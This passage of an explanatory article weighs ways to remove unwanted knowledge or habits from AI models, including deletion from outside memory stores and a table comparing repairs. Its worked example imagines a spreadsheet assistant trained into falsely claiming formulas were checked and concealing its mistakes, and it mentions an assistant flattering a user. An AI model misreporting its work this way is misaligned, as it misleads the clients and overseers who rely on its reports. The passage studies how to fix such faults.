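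Much of the collateral damage from REX was in subjects related to the target. When the target was hazardous biology, biology and health questions accounted for between 57 and 75% of the loss on MMLU, although they make up 15% of the test.

Expert modules are most useful when each one contains just what someone later asks to remove. FlexOlmo separates data by owner or kind, so it can drop a newspaper's articles, but it can't drop one false article and keep the rest. The modules of Roland and colleagues divide knowledge by subject and have the same limitation. If a useful skill and a harmful disposition came from the same collection, they would end up in the same expert.

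### Memories kept in an outside store

Facts about users are often easier to keep outside the network, as saved notes. Deleting a note doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model's ability to do arithmetic. Some habits may be stored this way too. An assistant might flatter one user because of a note that he dislikes criticism, and deleting the note could stop the flattery.

But a deleted note can leave traces. Suppose a user tells an assistant about an illness on Monday. The assistant saves the conversation, and a search program indexes it. On Friday, another program writes a summary of the week that mentions the illness. A cache keeps a reply based on the summary, and the company later fine-tunes the model on saved conversations. Deleting Monday's conversation leaves the index entry, the summary, the cached reply and any changes fine-tuning made to the weights. A backup could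 also restore the conversation.

Xu and colleagues propose treating such a system as a network of components, with arrows showing which components copy, summarize or otherwise depend on others. To delete an item, the developer follows the arrows from it and deals with every component that could reveal it or bring it back. This requires records of where each summary and copy came from. Another company's confirmation that it has deleted its copy doesn't prove that the item is gone.

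With complete records, a developer can sometimes rebuild the affected notes by restoring a state from before Monday and having the programs reprocess the messages without the one about the illness. The new summary should contain everything else from the week. It may still differ from the summary that would exist if that message had never been sent, because the user's later messages were partly replies to an assistant that had information about the illness.

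The check also has to continue after the deletion. A model that still has the item in its weights may write it into a new note, and the item may carry over from an old summary to the next one. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing immediately and again after later conversations and updates.

### Choosing between the repairs

| Repair | What the developer must know | What is lost | Can the fault return? | Cost |
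|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | When the fault arose | Everything learned since | Only if later training teaches it again | Very low, plus any training to be repeated |
| Retrain on filtered data | Which texts taught the fault | Useful content in those texts | Slowly for knowledge; filtering may not remove attitudes | A full training run |
| Train on corrected examples | What good answers look like | Some quality may remain unrecovered | Not yet tested for long-term return | Rewriting and a short round of training |
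| Steer | A direction for the trait | Some coherence or style | Yes, as soon as steering stops | Small, but continues with every reply |
| Distil a suppressed model | How to stop the fault from showing | Skills the teacher doesn't show | Slowly in tests on knowledge and skills; untested for attitudes | 60–80% of retraining in small tests |
| Leave out an expert | Which data to separate before training | Everything else that expert contributed | Only if the model learns it again or receives it from outside | Low at removal, with planning and some lost performance beforehand |
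| Delete from an outside store | Every copy and summary | The deleted notes | Yes, from any copy that was missed | Low if good records exist |

### An assistant that repairs spreadsheets and hides its mistakes

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant to repair spreadsheets, and some of the training examples contain false assurances that every formula has been checked, when none have. The assistant becomes good at repairing spreadsheets but also starts to conceal its mistakes, including in unrelated work. The company wants to remove the tendency to conceal mistakes without making the assistant worse at repairing spreadsheets.

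If the company saved the version of the model from before this stage, it should go back to that version and repeat the training with better examples. Going back removes the skill along with the fault, but the company can teach the skill again in one fine-tuning stage. A second model can compare each claim in the replies with the record of what was actually checked and correct the false ones, so the company doesn't have to find every bad example by hand. If the company doubts that it can catch them all, it could confine what the model learns from suspicious examples to weights that can be removed later, as in the experiments on cheating.

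If the earlier version is gone but the bad examples are known, corrective training is the best first choice. The company keeps the spreadsheet tasks and their correct solutions, but rewrites the replies so that the assistant admits which formulas are unchecked. This should preserve the skill better than deleting the examples, since the assistant still practises the same work. Epifano's results suggest that the visible improvement could be large and quick. They don't show that it will last, so the company should test the assistant again after later training, on tasks that closely resemble the bad examples.

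If the company has neither the earlier version nor the bad examples, it can write honest replies to new spreadsheet tasks and train the assistant on those. This may work, because correct answers to other medical questions repaired Epifano's models about as well as corrections of the original answers did. In the meantime, steering could reduce the concealment if the company can find a suitable direction. This may be enough for an assistant that runs only on the company's own computers, provided someone keeps checking its claims.

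If the company published the weights, it would need a more thorough repair, because strangers could then train the assistant further. The company could distil the corrected assistant into a fresh network, using many spreadsheet tasks and general text. A program should check the claims in each reply against the record before the reply enters the training set, or the new network will learn any concealment that remains. This is the most expensive option, and no experiment described here has tested it on a disposition like this one.

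The assistant's saved notes also need review. A note with an instruction to assure clients that all formulas have been checked could produce the habit even in a network that had never learned it.
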